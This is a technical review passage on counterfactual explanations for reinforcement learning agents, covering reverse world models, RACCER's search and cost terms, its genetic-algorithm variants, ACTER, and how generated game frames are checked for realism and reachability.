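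### World models that run backwards

A world model is a network that predicts the next observation from what has happened so far and the agent's action. Many recent ones are presented as capable of "counterfactual prediction", which usually means predicting what would follow from a different action. For example, *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) lists models, including one from Waymo, that show what a drive would look like after a different manoeuvre. A counterfactual state would instead show what would have made the car choose that manoeuvre. Saulières also makes this distinction, putting the six works that compare an agent's actual path with an alternative one in a separate category.

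In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) answer the second question by running a world model backwards. They start from DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy inside that model. DreamerV3 represents each moment with a summary of the past, *h_t*, and a code for the current image, *z_t*. Its forward model predicts the next code, and a decoder turns codes into images.

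The reverse model has the same design and learns from the same recordings, but Singh and colleagues reverse each sequence, remove the rewards, and pair each image with the action that led to it. The model therefore learns to predict the earlier image from the later one and the action between them. Both models have 25 million parameters and train alongside the agent.

To explain a decision, the user names the action that the agent should have taken. The forward model predicts the state that this action would have led to. The reverse model then generates the explanation, which is a state from which the same action would have led to the predicted state.

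At first sight, this should just return the query state, since that's where the prediction started. Bayes' rule shows why it may not:

$$\Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t) \;\propto\; \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\;\mu(a_t \mid s_t)\;\rho(s_t)$$

The factor ρ is how often a state occurs in the recordings, and μ is how often the agent took the action there. If the agent rarely took the named action in states like the query state, μ is small, and the reverse model favours similar states where the agent did take it. The agent's policy affects the generated state only through μ, so the agent might not choose the action in that state. The recordings also contain actions from early in training, when the agent still played badly. The method does not check the generated state against the current policy, and it has no term that keeps the generated state close to the query state.

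Singh and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world where an agent makes coffee from ingredients such as lava. They trained each agent on one fixed layout, then moved, blocked or removed an object so that the agent failed. Participants were asked to name the cause of the failure, which guessing would get right one time in 16. The 37 people who saw the generated images were right in 65% of their answers, compared with 27% for the 33 who saw only the agent's actual states.

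The difference is large, but the setting made the reverse model's task easy. The model was trained only on the intact layout, so its pictures were bound to resemble that layout, and people could find the tampering by comparing two images. A stored screenshot from training might have helped just as much, but the control group didn't get one. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse model is limited to the kinds of states the agent trained on, and they suggest more exploration during training to widen its range.

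When an agent learns inside a world model, errors in the generated frames can be informative. Wenninghoff and Schwammberger point out in *Interpretable World Model Imaginations as Deep Reinforcement Learning Explanation* that such an agent's performance depends on its world model as well as its policy. If the forward model generates a door where there's a wall, the policy may have learned to walk through it. A separately trained GAN's mistakes don't reveal this, because the agent never learned from the GAN. The reverse model's mistakes are also harder to interpret, because the agent didn't learn from that model either.

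Larger video models can already generate altered scenes, but for purposes other than explaining an agent's choice. *Counterfactual World Models via Digital Twin-conditioned Video Diffusion* (2025) converts a scene into an explicit description of its objects, uses a language model to predict the effects of a given change, and renders the result as video. *CounterScene* (2026) comes closer by finding the one road user whose behaviour keeps a traffic scene safe and changing that behaviour as little as possible to make the scene dangerous. However, it aims for a dangerous outcome rather than a different action, so the driving program may take the same action before and after the change.

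These models can also change parts of the scene that should stay the same. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) compares pairs of generated videos that should differ only in the effects of one change. In some pairs, a platform's size, shape and orientation also changed, or new objects appeared. A viewer of such a pair can't tell whether the agent responded to the intended change or to an unintended one.

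### Choosing the edit first

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start with an edit to a real street scene and measure how much it changes the driving program's plan, rather than starting with an action and generating an edit that produces it. Their main edit removes a pedestrian. One network finds the pedestrian's outline and another fills the gap with plausible background.

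They then checked the edit in ways that would also suit generated game frames. An independent detector found the pedestrian in all the original images but in only 8.5% of the edited ones. To measure the effect of the filling itself, they pasted the same kind of patch onto empty road. Doing this had 5% to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian. They also gave the scene a night-like tint, which shouldn't change the correct plan.

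In 246 scenes with a pedestrian nearby, the tint changed the plans of all six driving programs more, on average, than removing the pedestrian did. The recorded car was standing still in most of these scenes, so the pedestrian often gave no reason to change the plan, but the tint should still have had no effect. The tint is much stronger than the usual artefacts of a GAN, but the result shows that an irrelevant difference in the picture can affect a program's decision. A comparable test for GANterfactual-RL or SAFE-RL would translate a frame to the action the agent already chose for it, then check that the agent still chooses that action. If it doesn't, redrawing the frame was enough to change the choice.

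## Searching the game for a reachable state

RACCER (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) finds counterfactual states by playing the game. From the query state, it tries sequences of actions until one leads to a state where the agent chooses the target action. It can therefore show a viewer the path to the counterfactual state as well as the state itself. Because the game produces every state, no network has to be trained to generate them.

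RACCER's search can use any action the game allows, including ones the agent wouldn't take, and the agent's choice in the final state determines whether that state counts. The search requires a copy of the game that a program can restart from any state. Gajcin and colleagues had to write an extra function to restart their bike-sharing simulation this way. Atari emulators can already save and restore a game, but the published tests use grids and simulators of driving, farming and bike sharing.

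### The three costs

Many reachable states may lead the agent to choose the target action, so RACCER ranks the paths to them by three costs, each between 0 and 1. For a path of *n* actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ through the states *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, with *s*₁ as the query state, they are

$$R = \frac{n}{k}, \qquad F = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(a_i \mid s_i), \qquad S = 1 - \Pr[\pi(s') = a']$$

*R* is the path's length as a fraction of the maximum *k*, which is 20 in the original tests. *F* is one minus the path's probability under the policy, so it favours paths the agent might take itself. *S* is the probability of missing the target action. To estimate it, the program plays the same actions ten times and counts the runs after which the agent chooses something else. The total cost is a weighted sum:

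$$L = \alpha R + \beta F + \gamma S$$

The preprint defines the last cost as the probability of missing the target action (equation 3) but estimates it as the share of runs that hit the target action (equation 6). Minimising that estimate would penalise reliable paths. In the version published in 2024, Gajcin and Dusparic corrected the estimate to one minus that share.

A run succeeds if the agent chooses the target action in whatever state it reaches, so ten successful runs may end in ten different states, and the viewer sees only one of them. A low *S* therefore doesn't mean that play will usually lead to the state in the picture.

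### Growing the search tree

One of the two original test games is the dragon gridworld, which has five rows and five columns. The agent can shoot the dragon only from the same row or column, with nothing in between. Trees and walls in the middle column can block the shot, and they may grow back after the agent chops them down. The agent has six actions, so there are about 3.7 million billion different paths of 20 actions. RACCER explores a small part of them with a tree search:

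1. Start a tree that contains only the query state.
2. From there, follow the action with the highest UCT score at each state until reaching a state whose actions the search hasn't tried.
3. Try every action in that state and add the results to the tree. Where chance plays a part, sample from the possible results.
4. Compute *L* for the path to each new state.
5. Use these values to update the average for each action on the way back to the query state.
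6. After 300 rounds, discard every state in which the agent doesn't choose the target action, and return the remaining one with the lowest *L*.

UCT stands for Upper Confidence Bound applied to Trees. At a state *n*, the rule selects

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left\{ V(n,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(n)}{N(n,a)}} \right\}$$

*V* is the average value of the states the search has found beyond action *a*. *N*(*n*) is the number of visits to state *n*, and *N*(*n*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried action *a* there. The first term favours actions that have led to good paths, and the second favours actions tried less often. After 100 visits to a state, an action tried 50 times gets a bonus of 0.30 × *C*, while one tried four times gets 1.07 × *C*.

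UCT favours high values, but the last step picks the lowest *L*, so using *L* unchanged in both gives the wrong result in one of them. The two papers list all three weights as −1, which makes UCT favour better paths but would make the last step return the worst valid state. Gajcin's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, lists the weights as 1, which corrects the last step but, as written, makes UCT favour worse paths. The code may handle this properly. A reimplementation can avoid the problem by using positive weights, ranking by −*L* in UCT and picking the lowest *L* at the end.

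Only *S* depends on the target action, and it stays at 1 until some run hits the target. Until then, the search favors short paths made of moves the agent rates highly, whichever target the viewer asked about. In a six-action game without chance, expanding 259 states would cover every path of up to four actions, so 300 rounds would allow a complete search to that depth. The states that RACCER found in the dragon game were fewer than three actions away on average. At that distance, a plain breadth-first search might do as well, though chance events would increase the computation it needs.

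### Comparing two paths

Suppose the search finds two valid states, one at the end of path A and the other at the end of path B.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length | 3 of 20 steps | 2 of 20 steps |
| Probability under the policy | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Runs that hit the target action | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Length cost *R* | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Probability cost *F* | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Miss cost *S* | 0.20 | 0.00 |
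| Total with equal weights | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Total with the weight on *S* doubled | 1.15 | 1.00 |

With equal weights, RACCER returns the state at the end of path A. Doubling the weight on certainty makes it return the other state, although the agent and the game haven't changed. Gajcin acknowledges in the thesis that it isn't clear how to choose the weights, since users may want different things.

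Chance in the simulations can also reverse the order. If path A had hit the target in seven runs instead of eight, its cost would have been 1.05 and it would not have been chosen. Ten runs are too few to distinguish these cases, because a path that succeeds in eight of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 50% to over 90%. Rerunning the best few candidates many more times before choosing would help.

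### Path probability and length

The probability term, *F*, also penalises length, because each extra action multiplies the path's probability by a number below 1. If the agent gives every action on a path a probability of 0.8, *F* is 0.49 for three steps and 0.74 for six. The extra three steps add 0.25 to *F* and only 0.15 to *R*, so most of the added penalty comes from *F* rather than from *R*, the term meant to penalise length. A user who sets the weight on *R* to zero would still get short paths.

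For a DQN agent, *F* also depends on how RACCER turns value estimates into probabilities. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, but RACCER applies a softmax. In the dragon game, the agent loses 1 point per step and earns 10 for a successful shot, so the estimates for good and bad moves can be close. Suppose the best action is worth 7, three others are worth 6 and the last two are worth 5. The softmax gives the best action a probability of 0.42. A path of three such moves, all of which the agent would certainly take, then has a probability of 0.07 and receives a policy penalty of 0.93. RACCER can therefore rate the agent's own play as very unlikely. Dividing the estimates by a small temperature before the softmax, as Samadi and colleagues did for their student network, would reduce this problem.

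Gajcin and Dusparic describe RACCER as fully model-agnostic, but *F* requires the agent's value estimates or action probabilities, so a program with access only to the chosen actions can't compute it. Without *F*, the method would be strictly model-agnostic.

In the thesis, Gajcin redefines fidelity as the average probability of the actions on a path, which removes the second penalty for length. (The printed formula divides by the number of simulated trajectories but not by the number of steps, so a long path could score above 1.) No version of RACCER scored above 0.32 on this measure, where 1 is best. Gajcin finds this unsurprising, because reaching a state with a different action often takes moves the agent rates lower.

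That may not be the whole explanation. If actions were picked at random, the probabilities the agent assigns to them would average one divided by the number of actions, or 0.17 in the dragon game. Every version scored below the random average in that game and in two of the other three environments. Either the paths consist largely of moves the agent rates as poor, or the code still multiplies the probabilities. If the paths are that unlikely, the cost does little to keep the search close to the agent's own behaviour.

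### How many questions get an answer

Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER on 500 queries in the dragon game, each consisting of a state and a target action. It found a counterfactual state for 377 of them, or 75.4%. In 80 of the 123 failures, the target action was one that a well-trained agent would never take from that state onward. Excluding those 80 queries, the search succeeded 90% of the time.

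The other test game was Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a grid to a goal and a move from an icy square may leave it in place. The search found answers to 323 of 400 queries, and 72 of the 77 failed queries were for actions the agent would never take. The other five are 1.25% of all queries (misprinted as 0.0125% in the papers). In the dragon game, GANterfactual-RL returned a picture for every query, but the agent chose the target action in only 58% of them, so RACCER gave more usable answers even though it left some queries unanswered.

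The results are less consistent for agents trained for a tenth of the usual time. Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that RACCER performs comparably on these agents, and it answered 77.6% of the queries in the dragon game, but in Frozen Lake its coverage fell from 80.75% to 43.5%. They don't explain the drop. A barely trained agent may repeat the same few actions almost everywhere, leaving few states where it would choose any other.

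A failed search can be informative if the agent never takes the target action after the query state. But the search also fails when it runs out of rounds, and the user can't tell the two cases apart. It would help to list the actions the agent chose in the states the search visited. If the agent didn't choose the target action in any of thousands of states, it probably avoids that action.

### When the agent would act differently, and why it acts as it does

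A later state shows when the agent would choose another action, but this may not explain its current choice. Suppose the agent in the dragon game moves up, and a viewer asks why it didn't shoot. RACCER might return a state two moves later, where the agent stands in the dragon's row and shoots. This is a good answer because the change in the agent's position made shooting worthwhile.

Suppose the viewer asks why the agent moved up and not left. RACCER might return a state in which the agent has gone up twice and then moves left. A tree on the left may have blocked the way at first, or both routes may have been equally good and the network's output happened to favor one. The returned state fits both explanations, because the agent has moved but the tree is still there. Removing the tree and leaving the agent in place would test which is right, and a search that edits the grid directly can make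 that change in one step.

Some causes can never appear in RACCER's answers. The agent can't move the dragon, so no path leads to a state with the dragon somewhere else, although the dragon's position probably influences almost every decision. The agent can't change the destination in Taxi either. STACHE could show that the destination doesn't affect a pickup because its method allows the destination to be changed.

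The problem would probably be worse in Atari games, where agents typically choose an action about 15 times a second. The nearest state where the agent chooses a different action could be the next one, almost identical to the query state. A limit of 20 actions covers only 1.3 seconds, which is rarely enough to remove an enemy unless a shot is already on its way.

The probability cost also pushes the search towards ordinary play. If it works as intended, the best state is often the next one in which the agent would take the target action anyway, which a viewer could find by watching a replay. Such states can still be useful. People who saw RACCER's states predicted the agent's actions somewhat better than people who saw GANterfactual-RL's. But prediction mostly requires knowing when the agent takes each action, which is a different task from working out which feature of the present state caused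 a choice.

### Searching the past

Gajcin and Dusparic use the example of a rejected loan applicant to distinguish counterfactuals about the past from those about the future. A bank could tell the applicant that a higher income would have led to approval, or that raising their income now will lead to approval next time. Gajcin calls the first kind a backward counterfactual and the second a forward one. The original RACCER finds only forward counterfactuals. A second version, RACCER-Advance, also searches the future, while RACCER-Rewind searches the past.

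RACCER-Rewind goes back a few steps (five in the thesis) and tries different actions from there to find alternative versions of the present. In the dragon game, it might find that the agent would now move left if it had chopped down the tree three moves earlier. This is closer to the usual meaning of a counterfactual, because the actual and alternative states belong to the same moment. They can still differ in more than one respect, since chopping takes a turn and the agent may now be a square further back.

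The length of a backward path is the number of actions in it, starting from the first that differs from what the agent did. If the agent went up twice and then left three times, and the alternative differs only in the fourth move, the distance is 2 (the fourth and fifth moves). Gajcin also allows explanations in which only chance events differ, such as a tree not growing back, but the distance formula doesn't define a value for this case.

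### A genetic algorithm in place of the tree

Advance and Rewind both use NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that handles several aims without adding them up. It works on whole lists of actions:

1. Start with 24 lists of five actions each.
2. Make new lists by recombining existing ones and changing some of their actions at random.
3. Play out the lists in simulation. Score each for distance, fidelity and certainty, and store every state in which the agent chooses the target action.
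4. Sort the lists into fronts. The first front contains the lists that no other list beats, where beating means being at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The second front contains the lists that only those in the first front beat, and so on.
5. Keep the best fronts until there are 24 lists again. If the last front doesn't fit, prefer lists whose scores differ most from those of their neighbours.
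6. After 25 generations, return all the stored states that no other stored state beats.

This method would keep both path A and path B from the table, because neither is better on every measure. Path B is shorter and more certain, while path A is more probable under the policy. Nobody has to set weights, but the user may have to choose between several answers. RACCER-Advance returned an average of 3.2 states per query in the dragon game and 9.9 in Frozen Lake.

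The thesis reports what share of queries each version answered. The highway agent chooses when to change lanes or speed, and the farm agent decides each day whether to harvest a tomato plant or how much to water it.

| Environment | Tree search | Advance | Rewind |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frozen Lake | 80.2% | 81.4% | 71.4% |
| Dragon game | 84.7% | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| Highway | Too slow to test | 100% | 100% |
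| Farm | Too slow to test | 32.3% | 35.3% |

Gajcin suspects that the farm results are low because that environment has more actions. It has seven, only one more than the dragon game, so this can't explain much of the gap. Six of the farm actions differ only in the amount of water, and the trained agent may rarely use some of those amounts. In the bike-sharing test, all three versions answered 99% of the queries, but any change of action counted as an answer, so that figure is weak evidence of how well they find a particular target.

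The two grids are small enough to check how many answers the genetic algorithm misses. Six actions give only 7,776 possible five-action sequences, and the algorithm creates about 600 new ones per query. Trying all 7,776 would show which unanswered queries have no answer within five moves, if each sequence is run enough times to cover the chance events.

The same searches can look for states in which the agent keeps its action. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) calls these semifactuals and gives the example of a car that would still have to swerve even at half the speed. Its objectives include a preference for unlikely events, because an unchanged action is more informative after a surprise. The searches found semifactuals for 87% of the dragon-game queries and for all those in Frozen Lake. Semifactuals could fill part of the gap left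 by forward search. If a tree grows in the agent's way and the agent still moves up, the absence of that tree wasn't the reason for moving up.

### Avoiding a failure with ACTER

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) shows users how an agent could have avoided a failure, such as a crash. Someone first defines the failure as a yes-or-no property of a state. The method then goes back a fixed number of steps and uses NSGA-II to find a similar sequence of actions that doesn't end in failure.

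The case for using actions is illustrated with a crash on a three-lane road. One counterfactual state shows that the car would have been safe in the left lane, and another shows the same for the right lane. But a vehicle was blocking the left lane, so the car could only have moved right. A search through possible actions reveals this, while the two states alone don't.

Each candidate sequence must avoid the failure when the program replays the episode with all chance events unchanged, including the behaviour of other cars. Among those that do, the algorithm prefers sequences that change few actions, change them by small amounts, change recent actions rather than early ones, and still work when the chance events vary. The printed formula for recency only counts the changed actions, regardless of when they happened, so it is probably missing a factor for the number of steps back.

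On the highway, the trained agent crashed in 247 recorded episodes. ACTER found action sequences that avoided 89% of these crashes, changing an average of 1.5 of the last five actions. When the other cars behaved differently, these sequences still avoided a crash 85% of the time. The best alternative avoided 53% of the crashes, but it had a harder task because it could change only one action, at a moment when the agent was uncertain. Success also depends only on the state after the last replaced action, so a sequence that delays a crash by one step would count.

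In the farm environment, ACTER found a sequence of actions that saved the plant in all 62 recorded failures, but the published score for robustness to different weather is 0.0. Unless this is a reporting error, these sequences worked only in the exact weather of the original episode.

ACTER's sequences explain the failure more than they explain the agent. None of its criteria uses the policy, so two agents with different policies would get the same explanation if they had taken the same actions before the same crash. The method doesn't determine whether the agent would ever choose the replacement actions, or what would make it choose them.

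Gajcin and Dusparic also tested whether the sequences help people. They showed 60 participants ten crashes with explanations, then asked about nine new crashes without explanations. Half the participants saw ACTER's full answers, and the others saw only which action to change, not what to replace it with. The two groups did almost equally well at finding the action responsible (42.6% and 42.2% correct) and at choosing a replacement that prevented the crash (17.0% and 18.5%). Those who saw the full answers rated them as more useful and felt more confident that they understood the agent. Every participant saw explanations of some kind, so the study can't show whether either kind helped.

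## Checking whether a generated state could occur in the game

RACCER can only return states that the game produced. A network that generates frames may produce states that the game could not, so someone has to check its output. Researchers use words like "realistic" and "plausible" for at least three properties: the frame looks like the game's graphics, the scene obeys the game's rules, and play can reach the scene from the query state.

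A state can have one of these properties without the others. A blurred Space Invaders frame can show an ordinary moment of play, while a frame that shows two player's ships can be perfectly sharp. In Taxi, a state with a different destination looks normal and breaks no rule, but no sequence of moves leads to it from the original state, because the destination stays fixed for the whole trip. It can still come up on another trip, so the agent has probably met it in training.

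### Whether the frame looks real

Olson and colleagues asked 30 people, none of them experts in machine learning, to rate how real Space Invaders images looked. The participants played the game for five minutes and then rated 30 images in random order on a scale from 1 ("completely fake") to 6 ("completely real"). Ten images were real frames, ten came from CSE, and ten came from the stripped-down model without the encoder, discriminator and Wasserstein autoencoder. The average ratings were 1.93 for the stripped-down model, 4.00 for CSE and 4.97 for the real frames.

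Real frames were rated a full point below the maximum, apparently because people who expect fakes doubt genuine frames too. CSE's frames were rated about two thirds of the way from the stripped-down model's frames to the real ones.

Olson and colleagues also report that the difference between CSE and the real frames was not statistically significant (p = 0.458, one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test). This is hard to reconcile with a gap of almost a full point. The test ranks the paired differences by size and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences, and a p-value of 0.458 means that the totals were nearly equal. If the pairs were each participant's average ratings, getting both results would require something like nine people who rated the real frames more than three points higher and 21 who rated the generated ones very slightly higher. That is possible but strange,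 and Olson and colleagues don't report which ratings the test paired.

Even if the p-value is right, failing to find a difference among 30 people doesn't show that there is none. The averages are better evidence, and they support the researchers' more modest conclusion that the frames looked almost real but had flaws.

Olson and colleagues had already published the same averages and p-value in 2019. The ratings therefore probably describe the earlier generator, which had no loss clipping and often left out the shots, and the later one may look better.

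The ratings also don't show what people objected to. Someone who has played for five minutes will notice blur but may not notice a missing shot, and a frame with one impossible object could still count as "most parts real". Including frames that the generator had rebuilt without changing the action would have helped, because any drop in their ratings would come from the rebuilding alone.

### FID and LPIPS

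Rating studies take time, so researchers also use automatic scores. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A program runs both sets through Inception-V3, a network trained to classify photographs, and takes 2,048 numbers per image from its second-to-last layer. It then treats each set of numbers as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and computes the distance between the two:

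$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

Here μ is the average of the numbers in a set and Σ is their covariance, which describes how they vary together. The subscripts *r* and *g* stand for real and generated, and lower scores are better.

FID describes a whole set of images, so it can't show whether a particular frame is possible. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) points out that FID can be extremely low for quite different sets because it uses only averages and covariances. FID also combines realism and variety in one number. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) reports that it depends on the number of images and even on low-level image processing. The covariance has about 2.1 million distinct entries, so a few thousand frames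 give only a rough estimate of it.

For games, the most worrying weakness of FID is that it may not reflect a wrong number of objects. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned a diffusion model on photographs of hands, all with five fingers, and counted the fingers in its output. When they raised the number of denoising steps from 25 to 100, FID improved from 29.86 to 25.21, but the share of images with the wrong number of fingers rose from 12.95% to 14.55%. FID probably improved because blurred or deformed hands became rarer. A second model, which generated an outline of the hand along with the picture, made fewer errors of both kinds than the first at 25 steps, but its FID was worse, at 37.69.

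Something similar seems to happen with game frames. Samadi and colleagues compared SAFE-RL with CSE and GANterfactual-RL, and show a Pong frame generated by CSE that has two paddles where there should be one. For the same Pong agent, CSE had the best FID of the three methods (0.178, against 0.181 for GANterfactual-RL and 0.225 for SAFE-RL). However, one frame doesn't show how often the fault occurred, and the scores for CSE and GANterfactual-RL are almost equal.

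For the PPO agent in Space Invaders, Samadi and colleagues reported scores of 0.180 for CSE, 4.991 for GANterfactual-RL and 7.129 for SAFE-RL, but they noticed that CSE kept producing the same scenes. A repeated scene may look real and still be unrelated to the query state.

The other score, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), compares two individual images. *AEROBLADE* (2024) explains that a program runs both images through a network trained to classify photographs and records the activations in several layers. It multiplies each channel by a learned weight, takes the difference between the two images' activations, averages it over the picture and adds up the results from those layers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) calibrated such features on a large set of human similarity judgements, and the features matched those judgements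 far better than older measures did.

Samadi and colleagues list LPIPS as a measure of visual authenticity, but they compute it between the generated frame and the query frame, so it mainly measures how similar those two frames are. A generator that returned the query frame unchanged would get a perfect score of 0. Comparing the generated frame with the most similar real frame in a recording would test realism better, but a missing shot would still barely change the score, because LPIPS averages over the whole picture.

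### Frames that break the rules

The published examples of bad frames include several kinds of fault:

| Game | What the frame showed | Method | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Two submarines | CSE | Count the submarines |
| Pong | Two paddles for one player | CSE | Count the paddles on each side |
| Pong | A faded ball | CSE | Look for a ball at normal brightness |
| Pong | A score of 7–1 instead of 7–0 | CSE | Compare the score with the query frame |
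| Ms Pacman | No Pacman | CSE | Count the Pacman characters |
| Highway driving | A car off the road | GANterfactual-RL | Compare car positions with the lanes |

Olson and colleagues published the Seaquest frame themselves. No frame in their generator's training data had two submarines, but the generator's inputs were apparently consistent with two positions, and it drew a submarine at each. The Ms Pacman frame appears in Saulières's survey. The Pong and driving frames come from Samadi and colleagues, who used them to show the advantages of their own method, so these frames show what can go wrong but not how often.

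The changed Pong score is a different problem from the others. The change probably has nothing to do with the action, but a viewer might think it does. A realism test won't find this fault, because a score of 7–1 is legal and play can easily reach it from 7–0. Cropping the score out of the training frames, as Huber and colleagues did, prevents the problem.

Viewers won't reliably spot frames that break the game's rules, because some rules are obscure. In Seaquest, only one of the player's torpedoes can be on the screen at a time, but a newcomer would see nothing wrong with two. Methods that paste in regions from another image or fill in a gap break such rules especially easily. Olson and colleagues criticize two such methods for this, both of which other researchers had developed for image classifiers.

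A program can check rules like these if it can identify the objects. *OCAtari* reads them from the console's memory, but a generated picture has no corresponding memory state, so the program must find the objects in the pixels. The procedure of Fu and colleagues would suit this task. One network rejects pictures too blurred or deformed to judge, and another counts the objects in the rest. On the hand images, the networks were right over 96% and 99% of the time, respectively. For a simpler test with geometric shapes, Fu and colleagues trained the counter on pictures with up to three shapes of each kind, although legal pictures had at most one. A counter for Seaquest would likewise need examples with two submarines, which a program could make by pasting a second one into real frames.

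When an agent receives four frames at a time, the frames need to be checked together as well as individually. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines a counterfactual sequence as valid if, for every pair of consecutive states, some action has a nonzero probability of leading from the first to the second. Applied to a frame stack, this rule would reject four copies of a Pong frame with the ball in mid-flight because the ball can't stay still, even though each copy would pass on its own.

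### The rule check in RACCER's tests

A gridworld state represents its objects explicitly, so checking it against the rules takes only a few lines of code. Gajcin and Dusparic counted a state in the dragon game as realistic if it contained an agent and a dragon and had trees and walls only in the middle column. A Frozen Lake state just had to contain an agent and a goal.

| | Dragon game, GANterfactual-RL | Dragon game, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER |
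|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Queries answered | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Answers that obey the rules | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reachability score (0 is best) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| The same, if unanswered queries count as 1 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 1.0 | 0.31 |

RACCER's 100% was guaranteed, since the game produced every state. The GAN's 100% in Frozen Lake is also weak evidence, because the rule is so lenient.

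The dragon game is more informative. The GAN produced a state for every query, though some were illegal. Of the 500 queries for the fully trained agent, the GAN gave a legal state for about 380 and RACCER for 377. For the barely trained agent, where only 47% of the GAN's states were legal, the numbers were about 235 and 388. So with the fully trained agent, RACCER's advantage is that it never shows the user an illegal state, since it supplies only about as many legal ones as the GAN.

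Besides being legal, a counterfactual state must make the agent choose the target action. For the fully trained agent, 58% of the GAN's states did. Gajcin and Dusparic don't report the share that passed both tests, but it must be between 34% and 58%. They suspect that the GAN did poorly because its design suits pictures rather than small grids, so the figures may not carry over to Atari.

### Whether play can reach the state

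To test whether a GAN state is reachable, Gajcin and Dusparic build a tree of possible play from the query state, up to 20 actions deep, and look for the generated state in it. A state in the tree scores the number of actions needed to reach it divided by 20, and any other state gets the worst score, 1. The GAN averaged 0.98 in the dragon game and 1.0 in Frozen Lake, so the tree almost never contained its states. If the few it did contain in the dragon game were about as few actions away as RACCER's, they made up roughly one state in 40.

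In Frozen Lake, every state the GAN generated passed the rule check, but almost none passed the reachability test. The states differed from the query state in 61% of their features on average, so the GAN probably moved the goal or the ice as well as the agent. A grid with a different layout is still legal, but the agent can't reach it because its moves don't change the layout.

The test measures what RACCER's search tries to minimise, while the GAN's training didn't involve the number of moves, so RACCER was bound to do better. The scoring also favours RACCER, because its average leaves out the queries it couldn't answer, while every GAN state missing from the search tree counts as 1. Counting RACCER's unanswered queries as 1 too raises its scores to 0.34 and 0.31, as the table shows, and to about 0.61 for the barely trained agent in Frozen Lake. A GAN state that differs from a reachable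 one by a single tree in the game also scores as badly as a nonsensical one.

Gajcin and Dusparic also give missing states the worst value for path probability and certainty. The GAN's scores of 1.0 and 0.99 on those measures in the dragon game therefore mostly repeat the reachability result and aren't separate evidence against the GAN.

None of this comes close to explaining the gap. A more serious concern is that the tree of paths may have been incomplete. There are far too many 20-action paths to try them all, and chance events add more branches, so the tree can contain only a sample. If trees and walls can appear anywhere in the middle column, most legal states with the dragon in its original place may be reachable with tiny probability. A score of 0.98 could then mean that the GAN's states are very unlikely rather than impossible.

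An exact test would take little compute. For a given dragon position, the agent can be on at most 25 squares, and each of the five squares in the middle column can be empty or hold a tree or a wall, so there are at most 25 × 3⁵ = 6,075 states. A program that merges identical states could list every state reachable within 20 moves and measure how far each GAN state is from the nearest state on the list.

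### Does an explanation need a reachable state?

Gajcin and Dusparic argue that a counterfactual that is hard or impossible to reach wastes people's time and makes them lose trust in the system. This is convincing for a loan applicant who wants to know what to do next, but less so for someone watching Pacman who just wants to know why the agent turned left.

Their other argument applies better to games. Suppose an agent needs a key to open a door and prefers the blue one. An explanation might show that the agent would have gone to the door if it already had the red key. That may be true, but it is misleading about how the agent plays, because the agent wouldn't fetch the red key.

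Elashkin and Grumberg take the opposite view. STACHE deliberately includes states that no sequence of moves can produce from the query state, because they want to examine the policy's logic in situations that may never arise in ordinary play. This lets them separately change features that change together in play. In Taxi, for example, a passenger travels only by taxi, so a waiting passenger can't get to another landmark while the taxi stays where it is. Editing the state to move only the passenger shows whether the pickup depends on the passenger being at the taxi's location.

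The usual objection to states that play can't reach is that the agent never learned what to do in them, so its response is accidental. This holds for a passenger who is waiting at Yellow to go to Yellow, which never happens, but not for a trip with a different destination. The agent has trained on all four destinations, even though play can't switch between them halfway. RACCER can also produce states that play can reach but that the agent rarely or never met in training, because it tries moves that the agent wouldn't make.

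Reachability from the query state is therefore a poor test of whether the agent has experience of similar states, which is what the objection is about. Searching a recording of the agent's training for similar states would test this more directly.

Experiments with people haven't settled the dispute. In the second study by Olson and colleagues, real frames from a recording helped people less than CSE's imperfect ones, so a real state can still be a poor explanation. But the real frames also differed more from the query state. In one of them the ship had moved, which hid the fact that the flawed agent couldn't see the ship. RACCER helped people predict the agent's moves slightly better than the GAN did, but that isn't decisive either. Although Gajcin and Dusparic had filtered the examples for realism, the two methods' states still differed in more than reachability, because many GAN states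 don't make the agent choose the target action.

Which side is right depends on what the explanation is for. An operator who wants to get the agent to act differently needs a state that can be reached from the current one, and the path to it. For predicting ordinary play, the states need to come up often, but they don't have to be reachable from the current one.

STACHE's approach is better for finding out what a choice depends on, as long as the edited state obeys the rules and resembles states from training. *Towards Responsible AI* describes a compromise for driving. A domain expert decides which background features may change, such as whether the driver could see a pedestrian or how slippery the road was, and every later step must be possible. The altered drive can therefore start from a situation that the real drive could never have reached.

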